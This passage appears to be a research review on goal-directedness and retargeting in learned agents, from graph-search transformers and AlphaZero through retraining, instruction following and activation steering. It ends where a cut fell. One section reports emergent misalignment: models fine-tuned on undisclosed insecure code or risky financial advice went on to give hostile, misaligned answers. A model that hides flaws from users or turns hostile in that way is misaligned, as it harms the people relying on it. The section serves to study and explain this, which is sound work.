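A graph is a set of points joined by links. The input to a graph problem usually includes the goal explicitly, unlike a chess position. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) describes small transformers that receive a list of one-way links, a starting point and a goal, and have to name the next point on a route to the goal.

The training examples strongly affected what the models learned. In randomly generated graphs, the goal was usually only one or two steps away, and models trained on these did badly when the goal was farther away. The researchers built a training set in which distant goals were as common as near ones and shortcuts didn't help. A six-layer model trained on it was almost perfect on new graphs with up to 41 points.

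The researchers traced how information moved through the model and found that it worked on every point at once. For each point, it keeps a record of which others can be reached from there. Each layer can merge these records. If point 1 leads to point 3 and point 3 leads to point 5, the model adds point 5 to the record for point 1. At best, each merge doubles the distance a record covers, so three rounds extend it from one step to eight.

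The goal enters at a known place, and the same mechanism works for any pair of points. This is one of the clearest examples of a learned process that accepts many goals. But every goal is still a point to reach, and a model trained on searches of up to 12 steps could manage 13 and 14 steps but no more. Training didn't require it to merge records as efficiently as possible, so it hadn't learned to.

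With the size of the model fixed, the share of training runs that succeeded fell almost to zero as the graphs grew, and larger models didn't clearly do better. Models that wrote out their search step by step needed fewer layers but still struggled with large graphs. The researchers concluded that standard training won't teach transformers to search robustly. They tested tiny models trained from scratch on one task, so that conclusion may not hold for large models trained in other ways.

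Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove a more encouraging result for depth-first search. It follows links to unvisited points until it gets stuck, then goes back one step and tries another link. Their proof uses a two-layer transformer that writes down each point it visits. One attention head gives a high score to unvisited points that the current one leads to, and another gives a lower score to the point the search came from, so the model goes back only when the current point leads to no unvisited ones.

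The researchers prove that training produces this behaviour and that it works on every graph with the same number of points. They trained on a single graph whose points they relabelled in every possible way. The proof also requires a fixed first layer and carefully chosen starting weights, so it shows that training can produce a search procedure but not that it usually will. In their experiment with 16 points, the model eventually chose a valid move in all 64,325 test situations.

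This learned search accepts new goals easily because the goal seems to determine only when to stop, not which move to make. A robot that explored the house this way could look for the cellar, the warmest room or any room with a window, as long as something could recognise the right room on arrival. But the search is inefficient. If a hall has 100 side rooms and the robot tries them in random order, it needs 100 moves on average to find the right one, counting returns to the hall, even though that room is only one move away.

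Ma and Sojoudi also show how a deeper network could use the goal to guide its search. With k layers, it can check before each move whether the goal is within 1 + 2^(k − 3) steps, which is 33 steps for eight layers. They set the network's weights by hand and didn't prove that training would find them. The check only works for goals that are points in the graph, so this better-guided search is less general.

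### AlphaZero's search

AlphaZero, the predecessor of MuZero, avoids the question of whether search emerges in training because its designers programmed the search themselves. Sandmann and colleagues describe the method as Leela uses it. Like MuZero's search, it relies on a policy and a value network to decide which moves to try. Slightly simplified, the search program explores the move with the highest

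Q + c P √N / (1 + n).

Here Q is the average predicted result of the lines that begin with the move, P is the probability the policy gives it, and c is a constant. The program has visited the current position N times and tried this move n times.

AlphaZero's goal enters its search through the predicted result at the end of each line of moves. To make AlphaZero maximise its pawns, an engineer would replace that prediction with a count of pawns and leave the search program unchanged. The same change would work for any other outcome that someone could score from the board. AlphaZero therefore does very well on the tests if we judge only its search program.

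Its policy network, however, has learned which moves help to win. If it gives a winning attack a probability of 50% and a pawn-saving move 1%, the second term of the formula is 50 times larger for the attack when neither has been tried. The value network doesn't help either, because it predicts who will win, not how many pawns will be left in twenty moves. Without useful guidance from the networks, the search has to consider far more possibilities. With 30 legal moves in each position, there are 810,000 sequences of four moves and about 656 billion sequences of eight.

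More computation can overcome some bad guidance. When Sandmann and colleagues gave the full engine enough time, it solved the puzzles that its network had got wrong, but it needed more search than it would have with the policy from the layer before last. In those puzzles, the value network was still predicting the right thing. A search for pawns would have no useful guidance from either network, and MuZero's search mostly failed when He and colleagues removed both kinds of guidance. Unlike MuZero, AlphaZero knows the rules exactly, so it could reliably find ways to save a pawn within the next few moves. Planning for pawns over a whole game would probably require new policy and value networks.

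## How much retraining does it take to give an agent a new goal?

An engineer who wanted AlphaZero to play for pawns could train new policy and value networks from scratch or fine-tune the old ones. The old networks have already learned a lot about chess, so fine-tuning them might take much less training. The difference roughly measures how useful an agent's existing knowledge is for a new goal.

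The amount varies widely. One game-playing agent recovered from a rule change with about 3% of the experience that training from scratch had taken. Other agents learned a new task more slowly than an untrained network, or never learned it. But slow retraining doesn't prove that an agent lacked useful knowledge, because its old behavior can keep it away from the new goal, and early fine-tuning can destroy skills it would have needed later.

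### Measuring the savings

A simple measure compares two agents that reach the same level of performance on the new goal:

savings = training needed from scratch / training needed from the trained agent.

Suppose an untrained robot needs 2,000 runs before it reaches the cellar nine times out of ten, and one already trained to reach the kitchen needs 500. The savings ratio is 2,000 / 500 = 4. A ratio of 1 would mean the earlier training made no difference, and a ratio below 1 would mean it slowed the learning.

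This measure leaves out the first round of training. If the robot took 3,000 runs to learn the way to the kitchen, its owner would have to give it two new goals, each saving 1,500 runs, to make up for those runs. That matters to an engineer planning the total amount of training, but not to the question of what the robot has already learned. Shah and colleagues used much the same comparison to define what an agent is capable of.

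In *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Manenti and Iannelli (2025) trained an agent with a high-level policy that picks a tile on a grid and a low-level policy that learns to go there. They then moved the goal to a different room. The trained agent needed about 6,816 more episodes to settle on a policy, while a new agent needed about 8,620, or 1.26 times as many. That is a small gain for an agent that had already practised going to chosen tiles. The retrained agent also ended up with a higher reward, which this ratio doesn't measure.

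### What else could explain fast learning

A trained network might learn quickly for reasons unrelated to what it has already learned about the environment. For example, retraining only its last few layers means adjusting fewer weights.

In *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022) trained agents to reach one goal in a small maze and then tested 173 goal positions, including the original. For each position, they copied the early layers of the trained network into a new agent, froze them, and trained only the later layers, which estimate the value of each action.

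They compared these agents with a network trained entirely from scratch, one whose frozen early layers had random weights, and one with no early layers. The last two did poorly, so having fewer weights to train doesn't explain the successes.

With a standard type of unit, many pretrained networks did better than a network trained from scratch on goals close to the original, but significantly worse on distant ones. With another type, which leaves only a few units active at a time, almost all the pretrained networks did better on both near and distant goals. This was true even of agents trained only to reach the original goal. An agent with a single reward can therefore learn something useful about a whole maze. However, these agents started each run in a random position, so they had seen far more of the maze than an agent that always takes the same route.

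The later layers had to combine the frozen activations in complex ways. When the researchers allowed only a weighted sum, as in a linear probe, none of the trained networks did better than a network trained from scratch.

Even a large reduction in retraining wouldn't show that an agent contains a search process. The frozen layers may encode little more than the agent's location, while the new layers learn which action is best in each place. Neither has to compare routes. A robot with a good successor table would need even less retraining, and it doesn't search either.

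Pretraining on a different task helps to show which knowledge matters. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026) tested this on Atari games. A standard agent scored 11.8 in Pong without pretraining and 12.7 after pretraining on Breakout, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. After pretraining on Space Invaders, it scored 5.9.

In *Enhancing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Motion Planning via Task Decomposition* (2026), a simulated robot had to slide an object past an obstacle. A robot that had first practised reaching and then pushing succeeded about 80% of the time within 0.4 to 0.6 million steps, about a fifth of the 2.2 to 2.6 million an untrained robot needed. But a robot that had practised only reaching took longer than the untrained one. Some familiarity with the same body was therefore not enough, and the speedup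 seems to have come from the practice with pushing.

An agent may also carry over old data along with its weights. DQN, a common algorithm, learns from a stored buffer of past moves. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) compared it with another algorithm, Disco, in the simple game Catch after the researchers reversed the controls. DQN did much worse than Disco when it kept its old buffer, but better when the researchers emptied the buffer at the switch. A savings figure for DQN would depend partly on what happened to its old data.

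### Exploring before there is a task

If exploration teaches an agent how its environment works, it should speed up learning when a reward arrives. Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021), in *URLB*, tested this with eight methods on twelve tasks for a simulated two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm. The agents first explored for up to 2 million steps, guided only by rewards they generated themselves, for example for finding something unfamiliar. They then had 100,000 steps to learn each task. (The zero-shot methods described earlier skip this second stage.)

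After 100,000 steps of training on a task, the best pretraining methods scored 40% to 70% of what an agent achieved after 2 million steps on that task. When the agents received exact measurements of positions and speeds, a randomly initialized network with the same training did about as well as most of the pretrained ones. Pretraining helped more when the agents had only camera images, probably because they first had to learn to interpret the images.

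More exploration didn't reliably help either. In 9 of 18 comparisons, performance after fine-tuning stayed the same or fell as the exploration phase grew longer. Laskin and colleagues suggest that better ways of fine-tuning might help. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) describes one such method, which combines fine-tuning with planning in a learned world model. The weak results of 2021 may therefore be due as much to how the researchers retrained the agents as to what the agents had learned.

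### Goals the old policy avoids

Retraining is especially hard when the old policy leads away from the new goal. Suppose the kitchen robot still goes east 1% of the time. Starting in the hall, it will reach the cellar in two moves in about one run in 10,000, while a robot that moves at random will do so in one run in four. Even if the trained robot has learned much more about the house, it may take far longer than the random one to find its first reward in the cellar.

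*An advantage based policy transfer algorithm for reinforcement learning* (2023) describes a robot that had learned to run in one direction and then had to run in the other. Fine-tuning the old policy worked worse than training from scratch. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, however, three agents scored close to the maximum after the researchers flipped the sign of the reward. When the researchers reversed the agents' observations instead of the reward, one of the three scored only about a third of the maximum.

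Cao, Kwon and Sadigh (2021), in *Transfer Reinforcement Learning across Homotopy Classes*, studied giving a trained agent a new reward in the same environment, where certain states carry a heavy penalty. In one task, an agent that had learned to pass an obstacle on the right had to learn to pass it on the left. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights in small steps, which usually shifts the agent's path gradually. A path that shifts gradually from right to left must at some point run through the obstacle, where the penalty pushes the policy back to where it started.

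Their remedy is to remove the penalty, let the agent learn the new route, and then restore the penalty in stages. The table gives the average number of training steps in thousands, with the reduction in brackets. "Over" before a number means that most runs had failed to learn the task by that limit.

| New task | From scratch | Plain fine-tuning | Penalty removed, then restored |
|---|---|---|---|
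| Pass the largest obstacle on the left | 77 | 241 (0.32) | 112 (0.69) |
| Land a spacecraft from the left, not the right | 163 | over 300 (below 0.54) | 38 (4.2) |
| Land a spacecraft from the right, not the left | 232 | over 300 (below 0.77) | 75 (3.1) |
| Walk with one leg joint up, not down | 2,290 | 2,059 (1.1) | 1,420 (1.6) |
| Feed a person whose head is tilted back | 494 | over 2,000 (below 0.25) | 416 (1.2) |

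Both kinds of fine-tuning started from the same trained agent, so the large differences between them come from the method. Low savings under plain fine-tuning are therefore poor evidence that an agent has nothing useful to build on. The last column may overstate the savings, though, because the untrained agents had to learn with the penalty in place, and removing it might have helped them too.

More recently, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied an option that an agent had learned to avoid. In *What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks*, they trained an agent called SpireZero to play *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game whose developers regularly change the rules. With one character, the agent took a card called Forgotten Ritual three out of four times it could. Then an update made the card useful only in combination with others. The rate at which the agent took it halved within about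 35 million decisions and soon fell to zero.

When the researchers restored the original rule, the agent had 156 chances to take the card and turned it down every time. They continued training, but the agent left the card alone for roughly another 200 million decisions. An agent can't learn that an option has improved if it never tries it, and this one started taking the card again only because the game occasionally put a copy in its hand during a fight. It took 400 to 500 million decisions for the agent to take the card about half as often as before.

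When the researchers made the move that enabled the weakened card, the agent often still played the card correctly, but it rarely made the enabling move itself. In another experiment, they gave an agent the experience it had been missing by forcing it to take a whole family of related cards in half of its training games. It then began to choose those cards in its other games too.

SpireZero's recovery from whole game updates also varied. After the update that weakened Forgotten Ritual, the agent regained the 10 percentage points of win rate it had lost with about 3% of the experience it had needed from scratch, which would be about a 33-fold saving. But it could still win many games before retraining, so it had much less to learn than a beginner. A later update changed 40 cards and cut another character's win rate from 55% to 21%. After 300 million decisions, the agent had regained only 10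 of those 34 points, no faster than it had first learned to play that character.

### Skills that disappear during fine-tuning

An agent may start with the skill it needs but lose it before it can use it. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with a simulated robot arm that had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push another object around a wall, in that order. The agent could already do the last two steps at the start.

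Plain fine-tuning took about as long as training from scratch. While the agent was learning to hammer and push, it never reached the later stages of the task, and changes to its weights ruined its ability to do them. Its success rate on the last stage had dropped to zero after 100,000 training steps. It eventually relearned that stage, but with a different policy, so it had gained little from the original skill.

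The researchers then stored situations from the earlier training and added a penalty during fine-tuning whenever the agent departed from what the original policy would have done in them. With this penalty, the agent completed all four steps 80% of the time. A related method worked in NetHack, a difficult dungeon game. The starting agent scored about 5,000 points and got worse with plain fine-tuning. When the researchers kept it close to its original policy in the situations it encountered, its score rose above 10,000.

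A network can also become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers to tell two kinds of object apart, then repeated this with new pairs for thousands of tasks. The networks got up to 88% of test images right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a network with no hidden layers, or worse, although the tasks had not become harder.

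The same problem occurred in a simulated four-legged robot. With a standard algorithm, the robot's performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, it failed in every episode, though neither the task nor the environment had changed. Most of the network's units had become inactive. Resetting a tiny share of the least-used units at each step largely prevented the problem.

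Dohare and colleagues conclude that an agent that must keep learning needs some random element in addition to ordinary gradient-based training. SpireZero is a counterexample, at least in its own game. Each training step changes its policy about a twentieth as much as usual. After 3.5 billion decisions, it adapted to a real game update as quickly as a fresh network that had learned to imitate SpireZero. An earlier version trained with larger steps ended up with nearly half of its units inactive.

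In *Reset & Distill* (2024), two standard algorithms completely failed to teach a robot arm to push an object around a wall after it had learned to sweep an object into a hole. The paper argues that earlier accounts of plasticity loss can't explain this failure well. Savings measured only at the end of a long training run might also be very different from savings measured earlier. The Atari agents described above had pretrained for 10 million steps. After 200 million, pretraining made no difference or did harm.

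### Does fine-tuning give language models new abilities?

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a base model, and then fine-tune it for particular uses. Early studies suggested that fine-tuning changes surprisingly little inside the network. Samyak Jain and colleagues argued in 2023 that it often adds only a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain intact. In their small models, an ability that seemed to have vanished came back after very little further training. In 2024, Nikhil Prakash and colleagues compared a Llama model with several fine-tuned versions on a task that required tracking which object was in which box. The same circuit, or set of connected components, was mainly responsible for performing the task in all of them, and it worked better after fine-tuning.

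Since 2025, researchers have argued about whether the same is true of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. The main evidence is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that succeeds on 1% of its attempts has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 tries.

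Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 5% of its attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first on 90% of its attempts but never solves the second. Its pass@1 has risen from 5% to 45%, but its pass@256 has fallen from almost 100% to 50%. Training has made the model more reliable but reduced the number of problems it can solve.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that the base models could already produce all the lines of reasoning that the trained models used, and that for some problems only the base model could still produce a correct line of reasoning.

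*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) shows that a different training method can overcome the limit found in 2025. The method identifies problems at the edge of the base model's ability, provides guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate the new reasoning. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 in Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Because the teacher introduced the new reasoning, the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning would have discovered it alone.

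Pass@256 is also an imperfect test of whether an ability is present. A model that guesses at random among 100 possible answers would reach 92% too. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing all 256, so a success after training may only look new. For someone who wants an agent to reach a particular state, it matters little whether training created the ability or strengthened an existing one. An agent that reaches the state once in a million attempts can't be relied on, and training that raises the rate to nine in ten has made the state reachable in any useful sense.

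### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

Fine-tuning can also redirect a model's behavior far beyond what its training data covers. Jan Betley and colleagues described the best-known example in 2025 and named it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and about 6% of the time on a larger set the researchers had chosen in advance, while the original model almost never did.

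Models fine-tuned on secure code showed practically no such effect. Neither did models fine-tuned on the insecure code when the users in the examples had asked for it for a security class. So the flawed code alone was not enough. It seems to have mattered that the assistant in the examples was giving people bad code without telling them.

Other narrow datasets have similar effects. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B gave no misaligned answers before fine-tuning on risky financial data, but 40.7% of its answers were misaligned afterwards. The researchers added a steering vector for honesty that they had extracted from the model before fine-tuning, which lowered the rate to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% with another. Since the old vector still worked, fine-tuning had probably left the model's representation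 of honesty largely unchanged. Steering also made the model score higher on an honesty test than it had originally, yet at least a fifth of its answers were still misaligned, so the misalignment went beyond dishonesty.

It is less clear whether such fine-tuning gives a model a new goal or a new style of response. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning shifted the model's activations in similar ways on training prompts and unrelated test prompts. The model's activations before fine-tuning also helped predict which questions would get worse answers afterwards. Both results would make sense if fine-tuning pushed all of the model's responses towards a certain character, though more on some questions than others.

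An agent with a goal should choose whatever actions lead to a particular outcome, even if those actions vary widely between situations. The rates above come from grading answers to questions, where the model had no outcome to bring about, and most of the answers were not misaligned. I think a change of style or character explains these rates better than a new goal, though a model could also act on such a character if it had the chance. To test for a goal, researchers could give the fine-tuned model longer tasks in which the same harmful outcome required different steps each time, and measure how often it found those steps.

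## Can language-model agents pursue goals they were never trained on?

Users rarely have to retrain a language model to give it a new goal, because it takes its goal as text. The strongest models can now win unfamiliar games without being told what counts as winning. But agents don't always follow their instructions. If each situation in training came with only one goal, an agent may learn to do the same thing there whatever the instruction says. Researchers can also change what these agents do by editing their activations, but they have seldom shown that an edit gave an agent a new goal.

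### Instructions as goal inputs

A language model's goal can be anything that someone can write down, whereas the designers of a goal-conditioned robot decide in advance what form its goals will take, such as a position on a map. Two stages of training make this possible. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, much of which describes what people wanted and how they went about getting it, as in recipes, repair guides and travel directions. Developers then fine-tune the model to follow instructions and use reinforcement learning on many tasks, each with its own instruction and test of success. The model earns more reward if it uses the instruction, so the instruction plays the same role as the goal g in a universal value function.

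Words also combine, so ten verbs, 100 objects and 100 places give 100,000 instructions of the form "put the cup on the shelf". An agent that has practised 1% of these may have seen every word. Most new instructions are new combinations of familiar parts, like the new patterns on the row of 50 switches.

Researchers may find it hard to establish that a goal was absent from training, because pretraining can involve trillions of words and the leading companies don't publish the text or a full list of their reinforcement-learning tasks. A search for the exact instruction would miss the same goal phrased differently. It's also unclear what should count as training on a goal. For example, a story about someone who fetches a key from a cellar presents reaching the cellar as a character's goal, but training never rewarded the model for going there.

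Researchers can avoid part of this problem by fine-tuning a small model on tasks they control, so they at least know what the last stage of training contained. They can also build new environments. Neither method rules out that the model has read about something similar.

### One situation, several goals

*EVOKE* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual way of training language-model agents encourages habits. On the checkout page of an online shop, for example, an agent should place the order if the user wants to buy now and go back to the cart if the user wants to change the selection. An agent that saw this page in training only when the user wanted to buy can do perfectly well there by always placing the order, without considering what the button does or what the user wants.

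EVOKE keeps the situation fixed and changes the goal. The researchers first fine-tune a model on successful demonstrations, let it act, and save some of the situations it gets into, including those where it is going wrong. A second language model proposes other goals that the agent could achieve from the same point. The researchers then carry out various actions from there, and the second model judges from the results which of them helped with each goal. Training teaches the agent to rank the helpful actions, P, above the others, N. The main part of the loss is

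loss = −log [ Σ exp(rₚ), summed over P / Σ exp(rₐ), summed over P and N ],

where r is the average log-probability that the agent gives to the words of an action.

Suppose the only two options at the checkout are to place the order and to go back. An agent that ignores the goal gives "place the order" the same probability q under both goals. Its average loss is −½ [log q + log(1 − q)], which can't fall below 0.69. An agent that gives the right action a probability of 0.9 under each goal has a loss of 0.11. If buying were the only goal in training, the agent that ignores the goal could also reach 0.11 by giving "place the order" a probability of 0.9.

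The other actions in N include wrong ones that the agent currently favours, so training makes it less likely to choose them. After each round, the researchers use the improved agent to collect new situations, then repeat the process.

They compared several versions of this training on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. All versions started from the same demonstrations and used Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. The table shows results on 134 games set in rooms absent from training.

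| Further training | Goals per situation | Success | Average actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One | 60.4% | 25.9 |
| Ranking | One | 82.8% | 16.0 |
| Ranking, with as many updates as EVOKE | One | 85.9% | 15.3 |
| Imitating the helpful actions | Several | 84.3% | 15.0 |
| Ranking (EVOKE) | Several | 91.8% | 11.4 |

The agent did best with both the extra goals and the ranking. On 140 other games, set in rooms from training but with the objects in different places, imitation did almost as well as EVOKE (91.4% against 92.1%), so it was noticeably weaker only in unfamiliar rooms.

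Guo and colleagues also tested for habit directly by building 812 pairs of goals that shared a situation but had no correct action in common. The agent trained only on demonstrations chose correctly under both goals in 19.5% of pairs, and more than half of its errors were actions that would have been right for the other goal. With EVOKE, only 6.4% of all decisions were errors of this kind.

The original Qwen model seems to have held information about the consequences of its actions before any ALFWorld training. The researchers trained linear probes to predict what an action would do, such as whether the agent would end up holding the object, from activations recorded before the action took place. They paid special attention to cases where identically worded actions had different results. The probes were over 97% accurate even on the original model, compared with 65% to 68% on a network with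 random weights. A fairly small amount of further training then made the model act on this information much more often. EVOKE's training labels depended on what the actions had actually done, so the training may also have taught the agent a few new facts.

EVOKE did better than the competing methods on unseen ALFWorld games with three different models, though with Qwen3-1.7B its lead was only 84.6% to 84.0%. It also raised success on a shopping website, but its average lead in answering questions with a search engine was small, 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points depending on the model. The unseen ALFWorld games involved the same six kinds of task as the training games, so the results show that an agent can learn to act on its instruction in new games, but they provide little evidence about new kinds of goal.

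### Robots that ignore the request

The same problem can be much worse in robots. In *MANIPSCOPE*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested twelve robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction as input. The policies were trained on RoboTwin, a collection of simulated two-armed tasks. Each of its block tasks has a single goal, and the instructions for that task only paraphrase the goal. A policy could therefore learn the task without using the instruction to choose among the blocks.

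In the main test, the researchers set up a scene with several objects, then reran it from the same starting point with a different target object each time. A policy passed only if the first object it moved was the target under every instruction. The researchers left two policies out of the totals, one because it took task names instead of instructions and one because it could hardly do its training tasks. The other ten passed on 39 of 1,000 starting points, or 3.9%.

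A robot that picked objects at random would have passed on 16% of the starting points. The policies did worse than that because, on 68% of the starting points, they moved the same object whatever the instruction was, and a policy that does this can't pass. An agent based on GPT-6, which controlled the robot through software tools, passed on 44 of 50, so the instructions were clear enough to follow.

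An ordinary success rate can be high just because the policy already prefers the requested object. Across the policies, success was 77.0% in a scene where the target was the smaller block, which the policies happened to prefer, and 1.2% in a scene where the target was the block on the plate.

Lack of skill is not the main cause of the failures, since nine of the ten policies could reliably do at least nine of the ten related training tasks when they got the usual instructions. The unfamiliar scene doesn't explain the failures either. When the researchers asked for the blue block in unmodified training tasks, five of the six policies they tested never moved it first in 100 runs, and instead went for the block that the training demonstrations handle first. However, two policies that shared a set of training demonstrations did respond to colour. In a scene with three coloured blocks, LingBot-VA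 passed on all ten starting points and π0.5 on six.

For one policy, a vision-language model chose the target and the policy controlled only the movement. On its own, this policy had failed from every starting point in three scenes. With the model's help, it succeeded from seven, six and three starting points out of ten. The policy could already pick up the other objects, but the written instruction wasn't enough to make it do so.

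Li and colleagues then examined Motus, a policy that predicts a short video of what will happen along with its next movements. They could tell which block the predicted arm was approaching in 77 of 80 cases. The real arm later touched that same block in all 77, but it was the wrong block in 46 of them. An agent's actions can therefore match its predictions even when it isn't following the instruction.

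They also replaced Motus's internal representation of the near future with the one from a run with the other instruction. This changed the commands to the arm's joints by about 0.030 radians, or 1.7 degrees, on average. The arm's average shift towards the other block relative to the original one was 0.56 millimetres, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 1.30, so the edit changed the movement without clearly changing its target. Changing the instruction itself produced a shift of 2.5 millimetres.

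This is a weak test of whether the representation encodes a goal, because Motus's predictions mostly didn't change with the instruction. The two original runs predicted clearly different blocks in only two of the 80 comparisons, so there was usually no different goal to transfer. The researchers also measured only the planned movement after the edit and never had the robot carry it out.

### Looking for the goal inside a language model

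An agent that does follow its goal is a better candidate for such edits. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved through mazes. They gave the model a text map with symbols for walls, open squares, the agent and the goal, and asked it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The model wrote some reasoning before each move.

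The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from completely open to maze-like. The model chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Reflecting or rotating the map, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The model could therefore use the goal's position as an input, at least on maps of these sizes.

GPT-OSS-20B also responded to things other than its goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Langosco and colleagues' agent had learned to collect keys because of the rewards it received, whereas Arghal and colleagues suggest that GPT-OSS-20B learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and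 that this association competes with the instruction.

The researchers then trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it started reasoning. Each probe took the activations and a square's coordinates and predicted what was on that square. A small neural network got about 70% of the squares right. On the grids where it did best, it scored 76% and a linear probe scored 39%, so the information was not in a form that a linear probe could easily read. The decoded maps were imprecise. They placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but often missed walls.

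The decoded map may help explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real map would have been right on the decoded one. But some wrong moves would also be right on a randomly blurred map, so a comparison with such maps would help show how much of the 58% is due to chance.

After the model had reasoned, its activations held less information about the map and more about the next move. The accuracy of the decoded map fell from about 75% to 60%. Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves together. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time using activations from before the reasoning and 66.5% using those from afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. The earlier activations were more useful for predicting the next five moves together, but even with them the probe was right only 7.3% of the time. That is well above the 0.1% expected from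 guessing, but the probe was still far from recovering a complete route.

To test whether the model used this information, Arghal and colleagues took pairs of 7-by-7 maps that differed only in the position of the goal or the agent, chosen so that no move was right on both. They copied activations from the run on one map into the run on the other. Copying one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers at once always changed it, provided the copying was done at the map or just before the answer. In a control where the same move was right on both maps, copying left the move unchanged in all 144 cases.

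In the maze agent, by contrast, changing a single activation was often enough to redirect the network. The success with all layers doesn't reveal much about where the goal is, because replacing everything the model has computed about the map is much like changing the prompt. Copying everything just before the answer may only copy the answer. The negative results cover only three of the model's layers, one at a time, so editing a few layers together might still work.

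### Changing the last word of a poem

In a 2025 experiment, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, changed what a language model was working towards by editing it. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets. They broke its activations down into features, which are patterns that tend to appear with one recognisable idea, such as a particular word.

In one couplet, the first line ended with "grab it" and the model ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the features for the planned word and added those for another, the model ended the line with the new word 70% of the time in a random sample of 25 poems.

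The rest of the line changed too. After a first line about moonlight, the model would normally have written about a peaceful night, but with "green" as the planned word, it wrote about a meadow. The edit had an effect only at the line break, so the feature did not simply make the model more likely to say "green" wherever it was active.

This is a limited case of retargeting. The planned word sits in an identifiable place in the model, and the model finds suitable words to lead up to different targets. The edit made the model end a line with "green", which the task gave it no reason to choose because it doesn't rhyme with the first line about moonlight. But the new target, like the old one, was a word at the end of a line, and Claude had surely read many lines ending in "green". The experiment also doesn't show that the model compared different ways of reaching the target. The researchers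 found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed some features.

Later studies of open models disagree about how common such planning is. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports signs of planning in 23 models, both in rhymes and in answers to questions. For example, a planned answer of "elephant" affects whether the model writes "a" or "an" before it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui could also read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break in three families of models. But when they copied activations between runs, only Gemma-3-27B turned out to depend on that information. The disagreement may be partly due to the different edits the two studies used. *What's the plan?* added steering vectors, which can push a model towards a word even if the model doesn't normally use the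 activations at that point to plan.

### How reliable are steering vectors?

Most steering vectors for language models target a trait of the answers, such as flattery or refusal, rather than an outcome. Their effects vary widely. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier tests in which a vector had the opposite of its intended effect on a substantial share of inputs. According to *SteerCheck* (2026), vectors are also sensitive to changes in the prompt and work better in some models than in others.

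Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, measured how often a vector works without harming the model's other abilities, testing seven behaviours in four models with 7 to 8 billion weights. For each behaviour, Raj used one set of data to choose the layer and strength of the edit, with a limit on how many percentage points the model could lose on three general tests. Raj then tested the same settings on new data. An edit passed if it still changed the behaviour in the right direction and stayed within the limit.

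With a limit of one point, 37.5% of the edits passed, compared with 72.7% at three points and 76.8% at five. The effects on behaviour carried over well to the new data, so keeping the damage small was the harder part. Some edits that stayed within the limit on the three protected tests still harmed other abilities, and some that changed the model's answers to multiple-choice questions had less effect on its free-form writing.

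For most purposes, prompting a model is easier than editing its activations. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 ways of getting two Gemma models to express a given concept, including prompts, fine-tuning and many kinds of activation edit. Any activation edit that made a model express the concept more strongly than a good prompt did also caused more side effects. Stronger edits generally increased both the expression of the concept and the side effects.

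Even a vector that reliably changes the output may not do what its name suggests. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) tested pairs of vectors meant to push a model towards opposing ethical views. In two of three models, both vectors in a pair moved the scores for both views in the same direction or left them unchanged. In the third, they did so on one set of situations and had almost no effect on another. Written instructions did distinguish between the two views. Someone who tested only one vector of a pair, and only on the view it was meant to promote, might have concluded that it gave the model that view. As with emergent misalignment, a change in the answers can come from a broad change of style.

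### Games that don't state their goal

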